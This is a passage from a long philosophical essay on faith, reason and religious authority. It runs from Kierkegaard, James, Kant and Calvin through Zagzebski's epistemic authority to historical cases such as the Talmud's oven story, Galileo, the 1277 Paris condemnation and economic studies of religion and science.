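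Ten years later, Adams (1987), in *The Leap of Faith*, was more generous to Climacus. He noticed that "probably" is sometimes the wrong thing to say. "Probably so" is a poor reply to "Do you love me?", and "Probably I was wrong to do that to you" is a poor apology. Likewise, "Probably Jesus rose from the dead" does not express faith, however high the probability. Adams now agreed that there is a leap from probability to conviction, but held that evidence can justify it. If a man finds it 98.5% probable that he has seriously wronged someone, he should simply be sorry, not 98.5% sorry. Adams also allowed that reasoning alone is unlikely to produce the joy and confidence of faith.

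In the postponement argument, Climacus complains that historical research never ends. Each generation of scholars finds new difficulties, so a person who waits for the results will never commit. Even someone satisfied with today's evidence has a problem, because new evidence could overturn her belief. If she would then give it up, she is not totally committed to it. If she would keep it anyway, her belief does not rest on the evidence, or at least not only on it.

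Adams accepts this reasoning but doubts that faith requires total commitment in this sense. Religious people have often thought they should be humble and open to correction, even about important beliefs. He adds that Christians are supposed to be devoted to God, not to their own beliefs. His point seems right, because someone who swears never to change her mind about God has ruled out learning that she was mistaken about him.

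The passion argument goes furthest, because it concludes that faith requires improbable beliefs. Climacus thinks infinite passion is the most valuable thing in religion, and Adams uses two rescues to explain why such passion requires improbability. In one, a man jumps into a raging river to save someone he loves, who is crying for help. In the other, the person he loves is silent and may already have drowned. He risks his life both times, but he shows more passion the second time because the chance of success is smaller. Someone with infinite passion would make the greatest possible sacrifice for the smallest possible chance of success.

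Adams grants that, as people usually understand passion, the man might love both people equally and only have more occasion to show it in the second case. But he thinks Climacus cares about what a person actually does and feels. Adams also objects that any chance, however small, could be smaller, so nobody could have the passion Climacus describes. And if a religious life is better the more a person sacrifices for it, people ought to give up truth, beauty and friendship for self-inflicted pain, which would be a greater sacrifice. Kierkegaard did not ask for this, but Adams thinks his argument implies it, and calls such an idea of religion "demonic". Some sacrifice may well make a religious life more admirable, but it doesn't follow that more sacrifice is always better.

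Adams also found that Climacus's believer has an objective reason to believe after all. This person wants, more than anything else, to reach the truth through Christianity. If Christianity is false, he cannot get what he wants. If it is true, he can get it only by becoming a believer, so he has nothing to lose that he cares about as much. The argument resembles the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who held that a chance of infinite happiness is worth any finite stake. The believer's reason does not make Christianity more probable, and it applies only to someone who already has this overriding desire.

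### When the evidence does not settle the matter

Later defenders of faith have mostly preferred the moderate form. In "The Will to Believe" (1896), the American philosopher William James argued that, under certain conditions, people may let their hopes decide what they believe. He was answering the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had said that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

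The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out these conditions. The evidence must be unable to settle the question. The choice must be live, meaning the person could see themselves accepting either side. It must be forced, so that there is no third option. And it must be momentous, because the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high or the decision is irreversible. Whether to believe in God meets these conditions for many people, but a choice between two religions is not live for someone who finds both ridiculous.

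James thought that Clifford cared only about avoiding error, while people also want to believe truths. The two aims can conflict, since a person who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also believes no truths. If someone thinks a claim has an even chance of being true, and believing a truth matters more to her than avoiding a falsehood, she does better to believe the claim than to suspend judgement. If the claim has only a 10% chance, believing it makes sense only if believing a truth matters more than nine times as much to her as avoiding a falsehood. James therefore needed to restrict his rule to open questions. Without the restriction, anyone who wanted a truth badly enough could believe almost anything, which is what critics such as John Hick accused him of allowing.

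James also pointed out that trust sometimes has to come before the evidence for it. Someone who refuses to be friendly until others prove they like him will probably never find out that they would have liked him. He thought religion might likewise require trust first. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because friendliness can make other people friendly, whereas faith can't bring God into existence. At most, faith might enable a person to notice a God who was already there.

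John Bishop, a present-day philosopher, built on James in *Believing by Faith*. He thinks that people's experience of the world fits belief in God and atheism equally well. If so, he argues, a person may take God's existence as true when deciding how to live, while admitting that the evidence does not show it. Bishop calls this a faith-venture. He adds that both the person's motives and what they believe must be morally acceptable. Someone who believed in a cruel god, or who believed in order to feel superior to their neighbours, would not meet these conditions.

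This avoids a standard objection to James, that people cannot believe things just by deciding to, because people can decide to act on an assumption. Another objection is that belief comes in degrees, so the choice is not forced. A person might be 60% confident that God exists and live accordingly. Bishop replies that people cannot accept the basic principles of a religious way of thinking by degrees, because they either reason from them or do not. But people seem to live partly by a religion, praying in some weeks and not in others, so his reply may be less true of most believers.

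### Choosing between rival revelations

Suppose a woman with no religion meets a Christian and a Muslim, and each urges her to believe without waiting for reasons. If she asks which of them to follow, she is asking for a reason. Locke had much the same purpose when he insisted that reason must judge whether a revelation comes from God. J. L. Mackie, an atheist philosopher, said that Kierkegaard was recommending "a sort of intellectual Russian roulette". The passion argument makes the difficulty worse because it would give her a motive to choose whichever religion seemed less likely to be true.

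Some of Kierkegaard's defenders reply that faith looks arbitrary only from the outside. They take him to mean that people who already have faith need not be embarrassed if they cannot derive it from premises that everyone accepts. This may help a Christian who is asked to justify her faith to strangers, but it does not help someone who has yet to choose a religion, or a Christian who has begun to wonder whether she should have been a Muslim.

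Kierkegaard did give reason some role in the choice. Climacus says that a believer cannot believe mere nonsense, because his understanding lets him recognize it as nonsense. The believer also uses his understanding to identify what lies beyond it. So reason could rule out some supposed revelations, though it could hardly narrow them down to one.

Many Protestants have answered that the choice is not really the believer's. The reformers taught that sin had damaged the human mind, so that people could recognise the truth of Christianity only by faith. Barth went further, holding that someone who pretends to start from neutral ground has already sided with unbelief. In *Faith Beyond Reason*, C. Stephen Evans defends the milder view that pride and self-centredness distort people's reasoning, but that people can partly recognise this and allow for it. If Christianity is true, these claims may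 be too, but a Muslim can say the same of his own faith with equal sincerity.

Duncan Pritchard, another contemporary philosopher, questions whether religious people face any special difficulty. He takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that all inquiry depends on commitments that people do not doubt, as a door depends on its hinges. A historian, for example, doesn't first prove that the earth existed long before she was born. If everyone's beliefs rest on such commitments, believers are no less rational for having some of their own. This is a good reply to someone who demands reasons for everything. However, Christian and Muslim historians share the commitment about the age of the earth but differ in their religious commitments, which Pritchard's argument defends equally.

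The wager has the same problem. If each of two religions promises infinite happiness and has some chance of being true, the expected reward of each is infinite, even if one is a thousand times as likely to be true as the other. Jeff Jordan accepts this and uses the wager only to argue against having no religion. Joshua Golding instead treats a good relationship with God as worth a very large but finite amount, so a path with a 30% chance of reaching it is worth three times as much as one with a 10% chance. The woman can then choose, but only by asking which religion is more probable, and fideists wanted to avoid that kind of question.

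James and Bishop can accept that their arguments do not pick out a single religion. They argue that people are permitted to believe, and two people can both be permitted to hold conflicting beliefs even though at least one of them is wrong. This position suits a society with many religions. It is less comfortable for a Christian or Muslim who thinks that God has commanded everyone to accept his message, because one person's permission to believe does not oblige anyone else to believe.

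Even the permission requires some reasoning. Bishop's believer has to recognise that the evidence leaves the question open, which requires knowing something about the evidence. A farmer who has never studied it would have to ask philosophers, and many of them think the evidence settles the question.

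## Does believing on authority diminish a person's dignity?

A farmer who asks philosophers whether there is good evidence for God is relying on their understanding in place of his own. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that people who live this way have often failed to grow up. In his 1784 essay "What Is Enlightenment?", he defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. He wrote that people bring this immaturity on themselves if they have enough understanding but lack the courage and determination to use it.

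Kant described a man who has a book to understand things for him, a spiritual adviser to have a conscience for him, and a doctor to choose his diet. The man need not think as long as he can pay. Other people gladly become his guardians and warn him that walking alone is dangerous. Kant thought the man would learn to walk after a few falls, but the warnings frighten him out of trying. He eventually becomes unable to use his own understanding, because nobody has ever let him try.

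Kant's objection in "What Is Enlightenment?" to letting guardians think for us applies even when the guardians are right. A man whose adviser always told him correctly what he ought to do would still have given up thinking for himself, which Kant valued most. Kant ended the essay by saying that governments would gain from treating human beings, who are more than machines, as their dignity requires. He called this reliance on others immaturity, and considered it most harmful and dishonourable in religion. So believers cannot answer him just by showing that their revelation is true.

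Kant held that an officer must carry out his orders and that a clergyman must teach his congregation what his church teaches, even if he is not fully convinced of it. But both must be free to publish their criticisms. Kant also allowed a person to put off enlightening himself for a limited time, but not to give it up for good. He did not allow any assembly of clergy to bind later generations to doctrines they could never revise.

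### When courage is not enough

Kant blamed people for relying on others only if they could have used their own understanding. If Aquinas was right that nobody can discover the Trinity by reason, a believer who accepts it on God's word is not being lazy or timid, because no amount of effort or courage would give her a proof. A blind man who asks a passer-by whether the traffic has stopped is not being lazy or timid either, because he cannot see it for himself.

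This exception is easy to abuse. Guardians benefit from telling people that a question is beyond them, and someone who has never tried to answer it cannot easily tell whether he lacks the ability or only the practice. Even if the question is beyond him, he can still use his own understanding to decide whether to trust the source, a judgment Locke assigned to reason.

Kant also thought that the exception never covers right and wrong. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he discussed the Genesis story in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Kant wrote that Abraham should have told the voice he was certain that he ought not to kill his good son, but not certain that the voice was God's.

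In the same book, Kant remarked that a pupil would accept ten persons in God as readily as three. The pupil has no concept of several persons in one God, and the number makes no difference to how he should live. The remark is unfair to theologians, who had reasons from scripture for saying three, but it describes fairly well someone who accepts the doctrine only because the Church teaches it.

### The collier's faith

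Medieval theologians defended people who believed on authority with the idea of implicit faith, in which a person accepts an authority's teaching as a whole. They needed such an idea because most Christians could not follow the creeds. The historian Peter Harrison recounts in *Languages of Belief* (2024) that, before the Council of Nicaea, the emperor Constantine complained that very few people could understand the questions the bishops were fighting over.

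Harrison traces the formal idea to twelfth-century Paris. Hugh of St Victor taught that simple believers trusted people whose expectations were more fully formed, and that both groups had the same faith but not the same knowledge. Peter Lombard, who wrote the standard theological textbook of the Middle Ages, said that some people "believe what they do not know".

But Aquinas thought every Christian had to believe the main articles of faith explicitly, including the Trinity and the Incarnation, at least as far as the Church publicly celebrated them. Christians could believe the rest implicitly, by being ready to accept whatever scripture contains. So a Christian who has never heard that Abraham had two sons already believes it implicitly.

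The best-known example of implicit faith is the story of a collier, or charcoal maker. When the devil asks what he believes, he answers that he believes what the Church believes. In longer versions, the devil then asks what the Church believes, and the collier says that it believes what he believes. According to *Vicissitudes de la « foi du charbonnier »* (Mothu, 2017), the story dates from after the Middle Ages. It spread in the sixteenth century among Catholics who valued loyalty to their ancestors' faith, while Protestants were calling for a deeper inward faith. The collier was briefly a hero to these Catholics, until the Catholic Church began its own campaign to purify people's faith.

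The collier's first answer, that he believes what the Church believes, is shrewder than it looks, because it avoids an argument with the devil about the Trinity that he would probably lose. But his second answer, that the Church believes what he believes, makes his position circular. The two answers together would fit any belief.

### Calvin's attack

John Calvin, the French reformer who led the church in Geneva, thought implicit faith was not faith. In *Of Faith. The Definition of It. Its Peculiar Properties*, a chapter of his *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, he defined faith as a firm knowledge that God is favourable to the believer, based on God's promise in Christ. A man with implicit faith knows only that the Church is right. He does not know this promise, so he cannot rely on it. Calvin thought such a man revered the Church and mistook this for faith in God.

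Calvin also complained that people who accept everything in the Church's name will accept monstrous errors along with the truth. His opponents excused them by saying that they believed each doctrine only on the condition that the Church taught it. On this view, a woman who believed a priest's mistake had not really gone wrong. Calvin replied that this was pretending to find truth in error.

Calvin still conceded that many things would remain hidden from believers until they died, and advised them to suspend judgement about these and stay united with the Church. He thought the disciples had a true but implicit faith before they understood that Jesus would rise from the dead. He also mentioned the Samaritans in John's Gospel, who first believed a woman's report about Jesus and later said that they believed because they had heard him themselves. Calvin approved of people who took things on trust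 while they were eager to learn more, but objected to people who were content to know nothing.

Calvin's attack is effective against the collier but much less so against Aquinas, who also required explicit belief in the main articles of faith. Kant's charge applies to Calvin too, since he wrote that the knowledge of faith "consists more of certainty than discernment", because believers rely on God's truthfulness and have no demonstration. Calvin wanted them to depend more on the Bible and less on priests, but Kant also counts relying on a book to understand things for you as immaturity.

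As Harrison points out, the Reformation left several churches with different teachings, so people could no longer simply trust "the Church". A collier who wanted to believe what the Church believed had to decide which church he meant.

### One faith for the learned and the unlearned

Defenders of implicit faith could reply to Kant that implicit faith treats people as equals. If faith required understanding, clever people would have a better chance of salvation. Augustine wrote in a letter that the Church's work would be almost in vain if Christ had died only for people who could understand such things clearly. On Hugh's view, a professor and a shepherd accept the same truth on the same authority, and neither can prove it. Depending on authority therefore doesn't disgrace the shepherd, since the professor depends on it too.

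Augustine also argued that everyone relies on what others tell them in ordinary life. In a passage of the *Confessions* that Harrison quotes, he lists things he believed without seeing them, such as events in history and the existence of distant cities. He was completely sure who his parents were, though he knew it only because people had told him. Few people would think less of someone for accepting such a belief on another person's word.

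This is a good reply for questions nobody could answer alone. But the professor also decides questions the shepherd might have judged for himself if he had learned to read, such as what a verse says. And though they may be equally ignorant of how God is three persons, only the professor can tell the other what to believe about it.

Aquinas tried to limit this second kind of dependence. He held that the unlearned should follow their teachers only as far as the teachers follow what God has taught. In principle, the shepherd then trusts God and not the professor, but the shepherd would need to know what God has taught to notice when the professor departs from it.

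### Assent that nobody can force

In *Dignitatis Humanae* ("Of Human Dignity"), a declaration of 7 December 1965, the Catholic Church's Second Vatican Council based the right to religious freedom on people's dignity as persons with reason and free will. Within the limits of public order, it said, nobody may force them to act against their conscience in religious matters. The council also taught that faith is free by its nature, so no one may compel anyone to become a Christian. It held that people have a duty to seek the truth about religion, but that they should do so by free inquiry, with the help of teaching and discussion, and should hold to what they find by their own assent.

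Aquinas held that the will moves the intellect to believe. Threats can make a woman recite a creed but cannot make her trust God. If she comes to trust him, the truth she accepts comes from someone else, but the decision to accept it is hers. Aquinas thought Christians should not force Jews or pagans to believe, but could compel heretics to keep a faith they had already promised to hold. Dignitatis Humanae, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 declaration on religious freedom, makes no such exception.

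Kant would have welcomed this freedom, but it does not answer his charge. He was writing about people who "gladly remain immature" and choose to let a spiritual adviser act as their conscience, so the collier may be as free as anyone and still be open to the charge. The duty to seek the truth is a better answer, since someone who inquires seriously uses her own understanding, even if she decides in the end to accept what an authority tells her.

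### Faith as a stage on the way to sight

Aquinas's comparison of believers with beginners in a science suggests another reply to Kant. Aquinas argued that people find their final happiness in seeing God, that they can reach this only by learning from God, and that they must therefore start by believing him. Faith is then the attitude of a pupil, and it ends when the pupil sees for herself. A child can take things on trust without losing dignity, and on this view everyone on earth is in the same position.

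According to Aquinas, God himself is present to the minds of the blessed in this sight of God, the beatific vision. They do not see him with their eyes or through an image or idea, Aquinas held, because anything created would be too unlike him. Since no creature could see God by its natural powers, he strengthens their minds with what Aquinas called the light of glory.

Aquinas denied, however, that they ever comprehend God. To comprehend something, in his sense, is to know it as fully as it can be known. A person comprehends a theorem by following its proof, not by accepting it because wise people teach it. God is infinite, so there is no limit to how fully he can be known. The light a created mind receives is always limited, so only God can comprehend God.

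Aquinas said that the blessed see the whole of God, but not wholly. He thought God has no parts, so no part of God could stay out of their view. In a similar way, a child at a concert may hear every note the conductor hears, but the conductor hears far more in those notes. Aquinas also thought that some of the blessed see God more perfectly than others because they have more love.

So the pupil never catches up with the teacher. This need not trouble someone who agrees with Kant, because Kant asked people to use their own understanding, not to have unlimited understanding. A person who sees something no longer relies on anyone's word for it, even if there is more to see.

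The lifelong wait is more of a problem, because Kant allowed people to postpone enlightenment only for a limited time. A believer also cannot question anyone who has seen God in heaven, whereas an apprentice can meet trained carpenters. If the vision never comes, the believer will have waited her whole life for an understanding that nobody could give her.

### Authority that a self-governing person accepts

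The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends belief on authority without relying on an afterlife. She argues in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that people who govern themselves well will sometimes let another person's belief replace their own judgement. In a later summary, she says that this "is not only compatible with autonomy, but follows from it".

Like Kumarila, Zagzebski begins with the trust that people have to place in their own ways of knowing. Since other people have the same faculties and try as hard to reach the truth, it would be inconsistent for anyone to trust only herself. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski holds that another person's belief always gives one some reason to share it, and a stronger reason if that person seems conscientious. An epistemic authority on a subject is someone whom a conscientious person would let seek the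 truth about it in her place.

Zagzebski took her account of what an authority does from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who had written about political authority. In one of Raz's examples, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who is supposed to consider the reasons on both sides. Her decision then replaces those reasons for the two people, who should not weigh them again with her decision added as one more. Raz thought an authority is normally legitimate if people follow the reasons that apply to them better by obeying it than by deciding for themselves.

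Zagzebski says much the same about belief. According to a review of the book by Alex, Joly Chock and colleagues, she calls a reason preemptive if it replaces a person's other reasons instead of adding to them. An authority's belief can be such a reason for someone who conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by sharing that belief than by working out the answer herself.

A simple calculation helps explain why this might be sensible. Suppose a patient answers 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions about medicine correctly, her doctor answers 90 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 34 questions, and the doctor will be right about 27 of those. If the patient always follows the doctor, she will get 90 answers right. If she instead follows her own opinion in a random half of their disagreements, she will get only 80. She would do better than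 the doctor only if she could tell which disagreements were among the seven she got right.

This is a strong reply to Kant's complaint about doctors. The patient has used her own understanding to find out whose judgement is better, so it would be odd to call her immature for acting on the result. The reply is harder to apply to a priest, because nobody can check his claims about heaven the way a patient can check a doctor's record.

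Zagzebski allows another justification, which suits religion better. A person may accept an authority if she judges that its beliefs are more likely to survive her conscientious reflection than beliefs she forms alone. But a religious community teaches its members how to reflect, so its doctrines might survive their reflection whether or not they are true.

Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that a person's own reasons should sometimes still count, because Zagzebski's rule gives bad results when the person already agrees with the authority. The patient and her doctor agree about 66 questions and are right about 63 of them, so she should be about 95% confident when they agree. When they disagree, she should be only about 79% confident that the doctor is right. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 90% confident in both cases.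 She should follow the doctor either way, but she loses information if she discards her own reasons. However, if she got her opinion from the doctor, their agreement should not make her more confident.

### Authorities who abuse trust

Jennifer Lackey (2021), in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, raises the more serious objection that an expert may use his authority to harm the people who rely on him. For example, a priest might tell a young woman that God wants her to give him her savings, and that her doubts are a temptation. She has good reasons to think he is wrong, including the doubts themselves and what her family has taught her about money. If his word replaces these reasons, she has no grounds left to resist him. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, whose opinions people weigh along with everything else they know.

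Zagzebski's defenders can reply that the priest's word replaces only the woman's reasons for and against what he says. She still has to judge for herself whether he is an authority, and she can change her mind. But what he says may be her best evidence that he is abusing his position. If she may not use her own reasons to judge that he is wrong, she will find it hard to use his claim as evidence against him.

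In *Preemptive Authority*, Thomas Grundmann, a philosopher who has argued for preemption, considers an expert who announces that it will rain millstones tomorrow. Most people would take this as an excellent reason to doubt the expert, and Grundmann counts Zagzebski and Lackey among the philosophers who agree. A rule that let people reject outrageous claims would help the young woman. But many true claims have sounded outrageous, and people who followed this rule would have rejected Copernicus's claim that the earth moves.

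Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version of preemption that lets people disagree with an authority in some cases. He argues that this version need not leave them defenseless against abusers. Some limits are easy to justify. A priest may be an authority on what his church teaches, but not on whether he should have someone's savings. Yet an abusive teacher is likely to say that everything is a religious matter, so his followers have to decide for themselves where his authority ends.

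Philosophers still debate what should replace preemption if they give it up. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what duties people might then have towards those who know more than they do, given the usual rule that people should believe what their evidence supports. The medical example suggests that people would lose little without preemption. A patient who correctly weighed her own opinion against her doctor's would still side with the doctor whenever they disagreed, unless she had some special reason to be confident. She would also keep the reasons that might expose a bad doctor. The main danger is that people tend to overrate their own opinions, so they may weigh the evidence badly.

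For a strict mystery such as the Trinity, it makes little difference whether believers treat the Church as an authority or an adviser, because apart from the apparent contradiction, they have hardly any reasons of their own that its teaching could replace. The distinction matters much more when a religious teacher tells them what to do with their money or whom to obey, because they already know a good deal about these things. Kant thought Abraham should have used what he already knew and doubted the voice because of what it commanded. But in Genesis God blesses Abraham for his willingness to obey, and Jews, Christians and Muslims have usually admired him for it.

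## What happened to inquiry where revealed truths had authority?

Abraham obeyed the voice he heard, but in a story from the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of Jewish law and debate from late antiquity, the rabbis overrule a voice that nobody doubts comes from heaven.

*Bava Metzia 59a-b* (2016) explains that Rabbi Eliezer and the other sages disagree about whether an oven cut into segments, with sand between them, can become ritually impure. An oven can become impure, but something that no longer counts as an oven cannot. Eliezer thinks this one no longer counts, while the other sages think it does because it still works. In the English text in COJS's *Babylonian Talmud Bava Mezia 59a-b*, Eliezer offers every imaginable argument but convinces nobody.

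He then turns to miracles. At his word a carob tree uproots itself, a stream flows backwards, and the walls of the study house begin to fall. A voice from heaven then announces that the law always agrees with Eliezer. Rabbi Joshua responds by quoting Deuteronomy, where Moses says that the law is not in heaven. Another rabbi explains that God already gave the law at Sinai and wrote in it that people should follow the majority. The prophet Elijah later reports that God laughed and said his children had defeated him. Sefaria's *Achnai’s Oven and “It is not in the heavens!”* notes that the Jerusalem Talmud tells the story quite differently, so it is safer to read it as an argument than as a record of events.

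The rabbis claim that heaven no longer has a vote, not that it is mistaken, much as a court may ignore a retired legislator's account of what he meant by a statute. Under this rule nobody can win a legal argument by claiming private access to God, so everyone has to give reasons that others can examine. But the verse about the majority, Exodus 23:2, seems in its plain sense to warn against following a crowd into wrongdoing, so the majority used its power to interpret the text to establish that same power. A vote can settle a rule of ritual, because people mainly need to follow the same rule, but it can't settle a factual question such as whether the earth moves.

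The sages then burn everything Eliezer had declared pure and expel him. According to My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59*, his prayers and tears make the crops fail and cause the death of Rabban Gamliel, the head of the rabbinic court. Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai* translates the ending, in which Eliezer's wife, Gamliel's sister, explains that the gates of heaven never close to victims of cruel words. One reading on Sefaria's *Baba Metzia 59b* is that the rabbis had to expel Eliezer to establish majority rule. The scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein thinks that God accepts majority rule in the story, but not as an excuse for hurting people. Rubenstein's reading fits the ending better, since the majority's leader dies.

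### Averroes on who may reinterpret scripture

Averroes, a philosopher and a judge in Seville and Córdoba, held that experts in proof should interpret scripture. His *Decisive Treatise*, which George Hourani translated in *On the Harmony of Religion and Philosophy*, is a legal opinion on whether Islam allows people to study philosophy. He concludes that Islam requires anyone who is able to study philosophy to do so. He argues that the Qur'an tells people to reflect on created things, that the best way to reflect is by proof, and that philosophers have studied how to prove things. Where a proof conflicts with the apparent meaning of scripture, he says, experts in proof should look for a figurative meaning.

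Al-Ghazali declared some Muslim philosophers unbelievers, partly because they thought the world had always existed. Averroes replied that the theologians had also gone beyond the literal text, since the Qur'an never says that God once existed with nothing else. One verse suggests that God's throne was already on the water when he made the heavens and the earth.

Muslims disagreed about who could find such meanings. One verse about the Qur'an's ambiguous passages can be read in two ways, depending on where the reader pauses. If the reader pauses after "God," it means that only God knows their interpretation, while people well grounded in knowledge simply believe. If the reader pauses a few words later, it means that those people know it too. Averroes chose the later pause and so, like the rabbis, relied on his own interpretation of a text to show that people like him had the right to interpret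 it.

Averroes did not want these experts to tell everyone what they found. He thought most people believe because of images and persuasive speech. If someone tells a villager that God is not really in the sky, the villager may lose his belief without being able to follow the proof that should replace it. Averroes held that anyone who tells people such things leads them into unbelief and so becomes an unbeliever himself. Ayesha Omar notes that he said he would not have written a word on the subject if others had not already made it public.

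This arrangement gave a few scholars much freedom without disturbing anyone else's faith, but it made their mistakes harder to find. Averroes, like other followers of Aristotle, thought philosophers had good proofs that the earth stands still, and outsiders who suspected a mistake would have had no part in the discussion. The scholars also needed a ruler's protection. In 1195 the caliph banished Averroes and ordered philosophical books burned, though he relented before Averroes died in 1198.

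### Galileo and the burden of proof

Galileo defended a similar rule in his *Letter to the Grand Duchess Christina* (1615), where he answered people who said that Copernicus must be wrong because the Bible describes the sun as moving. He agreed that the Bible is never untrue "whenever its true meaning is understood", but he thought this meaning could differ greatly from the literal words. The Bible mentions God's hands and anger to suit ordinary readers, and it might describe the sun as moving for the same reason. He argued that people who study nature should therefore begin from observation and proof.

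In the same letter, he quoted Augustine's warning that unbelievers who catch Christians in mistakes about nature will not believe the Bible about the resurrection. This is Croesus's test in reverse, since a church that takes a position on astronomy risks the credibility of its other teachings.

Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading theologian in Rome, accepted part of this. He wrote in April 1615 that if someone proved that the earth moves, theologians would have to say that they had misunderstood the Bible. But he doubted that anyone could, and wanted to keep the traditional reading unless someone did. Galileo had no proof. His telescope had shown that Venus goes round the sun, but the sun might still carry Venus round the earth. Astronomers did not find direct evidence of the earth's motion until 1728.

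In February 1616, theologians advising the Inquisition judged the idea of a motionless sun absurd in philosophy and formally heretical. In March, the Congregation of the Index, the office that listed forbidden books, declared the earth's motion contrary to scripture and suspended Copernicus's book until censors corrected it. Bellarmine told Galileo to give up the theory. Galileo returned to it in a dialogue published in 1632, and on 22 June 1633 the Inquisition found him "vehemently suspected of heresy", namely of believing that the sun stands still and that a person may defend an opinion as probable after the Church has declared it contrary to scripture. Galileo recanted, the Inquisition banned his dialogue, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

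The judges' second objection probably mattered more for science. Bellarmine's rule was that theologians should wait for a proof, but people usually prove a theory only after someone has spent years defending it as probable. By punishing people who argued for an unproved theory, the Inquisition made a proof less likely. Astronomers could still use Copernicus's theory to calculate the positions of the planets, as long as they did not say it was true.

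### Did a ban in Paris help science?

The French physicist and historian of physics Pierre Duhem thought that an earlier act of censorship had helped science. On 7 March 1277, Stephen Tempier, the bishop of Paris, forbade the teaching of 219 theses being discussed in the university's faculty of arts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277*, anyone who taught or listened to them would be excommunicated unless they turned themselves in within seven days.

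The theses concerned God's power and knowledge, angels, free will and the eternity of the world, among other subjects. Nobody is sure whose views they were. Roland Hissette searched the works of the most likely teachers, along with three anonymous writings, and found probable sources for only 79 of the theses. Some historians think other theses came from Aquinas.

Several of the theses Tempier condemned in 1277 limited what God could do. Aristotle had argued that there can be only one world and that a vacuum is impossible. Some philosophers inferred that God could not make a second world, or move the heavens in a straight line, because moving them would leave a vacuum behind. After the condemnation, teachers in Paris could no longer say so. They began to ask how a body would fall in a vacuum, or which way a stone would fall if there were two earths. Duhem argued that Tempier had freed scholars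 from Aristotle and that modern science began with the condemnation.

No historian in the field still accepts that date, though Edward Grant has defended a more careful version of Duhem's view. *The condemnations of Paris of 1277 and the origins of modern science* questions Duhem's use of John Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher in Paris. Aristotle thought the surrounding air keeps a thrown stone moving, whereas Buridan thought the stone is kept moving by an impetus it receives from the thrower. Duhem took this to mean that Buridan rejected Aristotle's principle that anything that moves must be moved by something else. But in Buridan's theory the impetus moves the stone, so he seems to have developed the principle instead.

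Duhem was right that the ban of 1277 made scholars consider possibilities that Aristotle had excluded. But they mostly treated these as imaginary cases, and did not run experiments to find out which were real. The ban also closed other questions. Peter of Auvergne, who wrote on Aristotle's account of the heavens before and after the ban, changed his views on whether the world is eternal. He may have found a better argument, but the threat of excommunication also gave him a strong reason to change his views.

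### Counting scientists in the Islamic world

Some economists have counted scientists over several centuries to test whether religious authority harmed science. For *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science*, Eric Chaney (2023) collected information on 31,888 authors who died in the Islamic world between 800 and 1500. He took it from modern library catalogues and from biographical dictionaries, some of them many centuries old.

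| Authors who died in the | Scientists | Attached to a madrasa | Secular officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900s | 4.0% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 1000s | 3.0% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| 1100s | 2.7% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| 1200s | 3.0% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 1300s | 2.0% | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| 1400s | 1.4% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

The number of recorded scientists fell along with their share. These percentages correspond to about 210 scientists who died in the 900s and about 40 who died in the 1400s, so the share didn't fall only because more people were writing about religion.

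Chaney connects the decline to the Sunni Revival, which began in the eleventh century. Conservative religious scholars gained salaried posts and control of madrasas, colleges that specialised in Islamic law. Meanwhile, the secular administrations that had supported mathematics and the translation of Greek science shrank. Chaney argues that the newly powerful scholars discouraged studies that threatened their authority.

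The geography supports Chaney's account. In the east, the share of scientists began to fall in the eleventh century, more than a hundred years before the Mongol invasions that some historians have blamed. In the west, where madrasas arrived later, it did not clearly fall until the fifteenth. Across 80 cities, Chaney also found no clear decline before a city's first madrasa, but a decline afterwards. In a seventeenth-century catalogue of books, commentaries on older works rose from under 10% of titles written before 1000 to over 30% of those written in the fifteenth century.

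However, the statistical evidence for a difference between east and west is fairly weak, and Chaney acknowledges he cannot rule out every other explanation. He also counts scientists without measuring what they discovered. Ibn al-Shatir, who died in 1375, kept time for the great mosque in Damascus and devised a model of the moon's motion that is mathematically equivalent to the one Copernicus later used. Historians such as George Saliba and Sonja Brentjes dispute that science declined, pointing to later achievements.

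Among the 963 scientists in Chaney's data, the share who were also religious authorities rose from about 7% before 1100 to about 60% in the fifteenth century. Chaney takes this as a sign that scientists increasingly had to serve approved religious purposes. But as Ibn al-Shatir's job suggests, mosques and madrasas may also have been supporting scientists whom nobody else would pay.

### Religion and patents

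*Forbidden Fruits* (Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2022) looked for a similar pattern in the present. It compared surveys of religious belief taken between 1980 and 2010 with the number of patents each country's residents applied for, adjusting for income, population, higher education, patent protection, foreign investment and religious freedom.

By their estimate, if two countries are alike in these respects but 10 percentage points more people in one call themselves religious, that country will have about 21% fewer patents per person. Adjusting also for the year and the country's main religion lowers the figure to about 17%. After similar adjustments, an American state where 10 percentage points more people call religion very important has about 32% fewer patents per person than another state.

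They do not claim that religion causes the difference. Science may weaken religion, or cities may both attract engineers and loosen people's ties to a church. The link between church attendance and patents is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for a country's main religion, and religiosity is not significantly linked to patents in countries that have been communist. Patents are also a poor measure of basic science, and people who tell a surveyor they are religious may have no opinion about revealed doctrines such as the Trinity.

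Bénabou and his colleagues also built a mathematical model of how governments and churches respond to discoveries. In the model, some discoveries erode religious belief and others don't affect it. A government can block the discoveries that erode belief, or a church can "repair" its doctrine by reinterpreting it, as Averroes and Galileo recommended.

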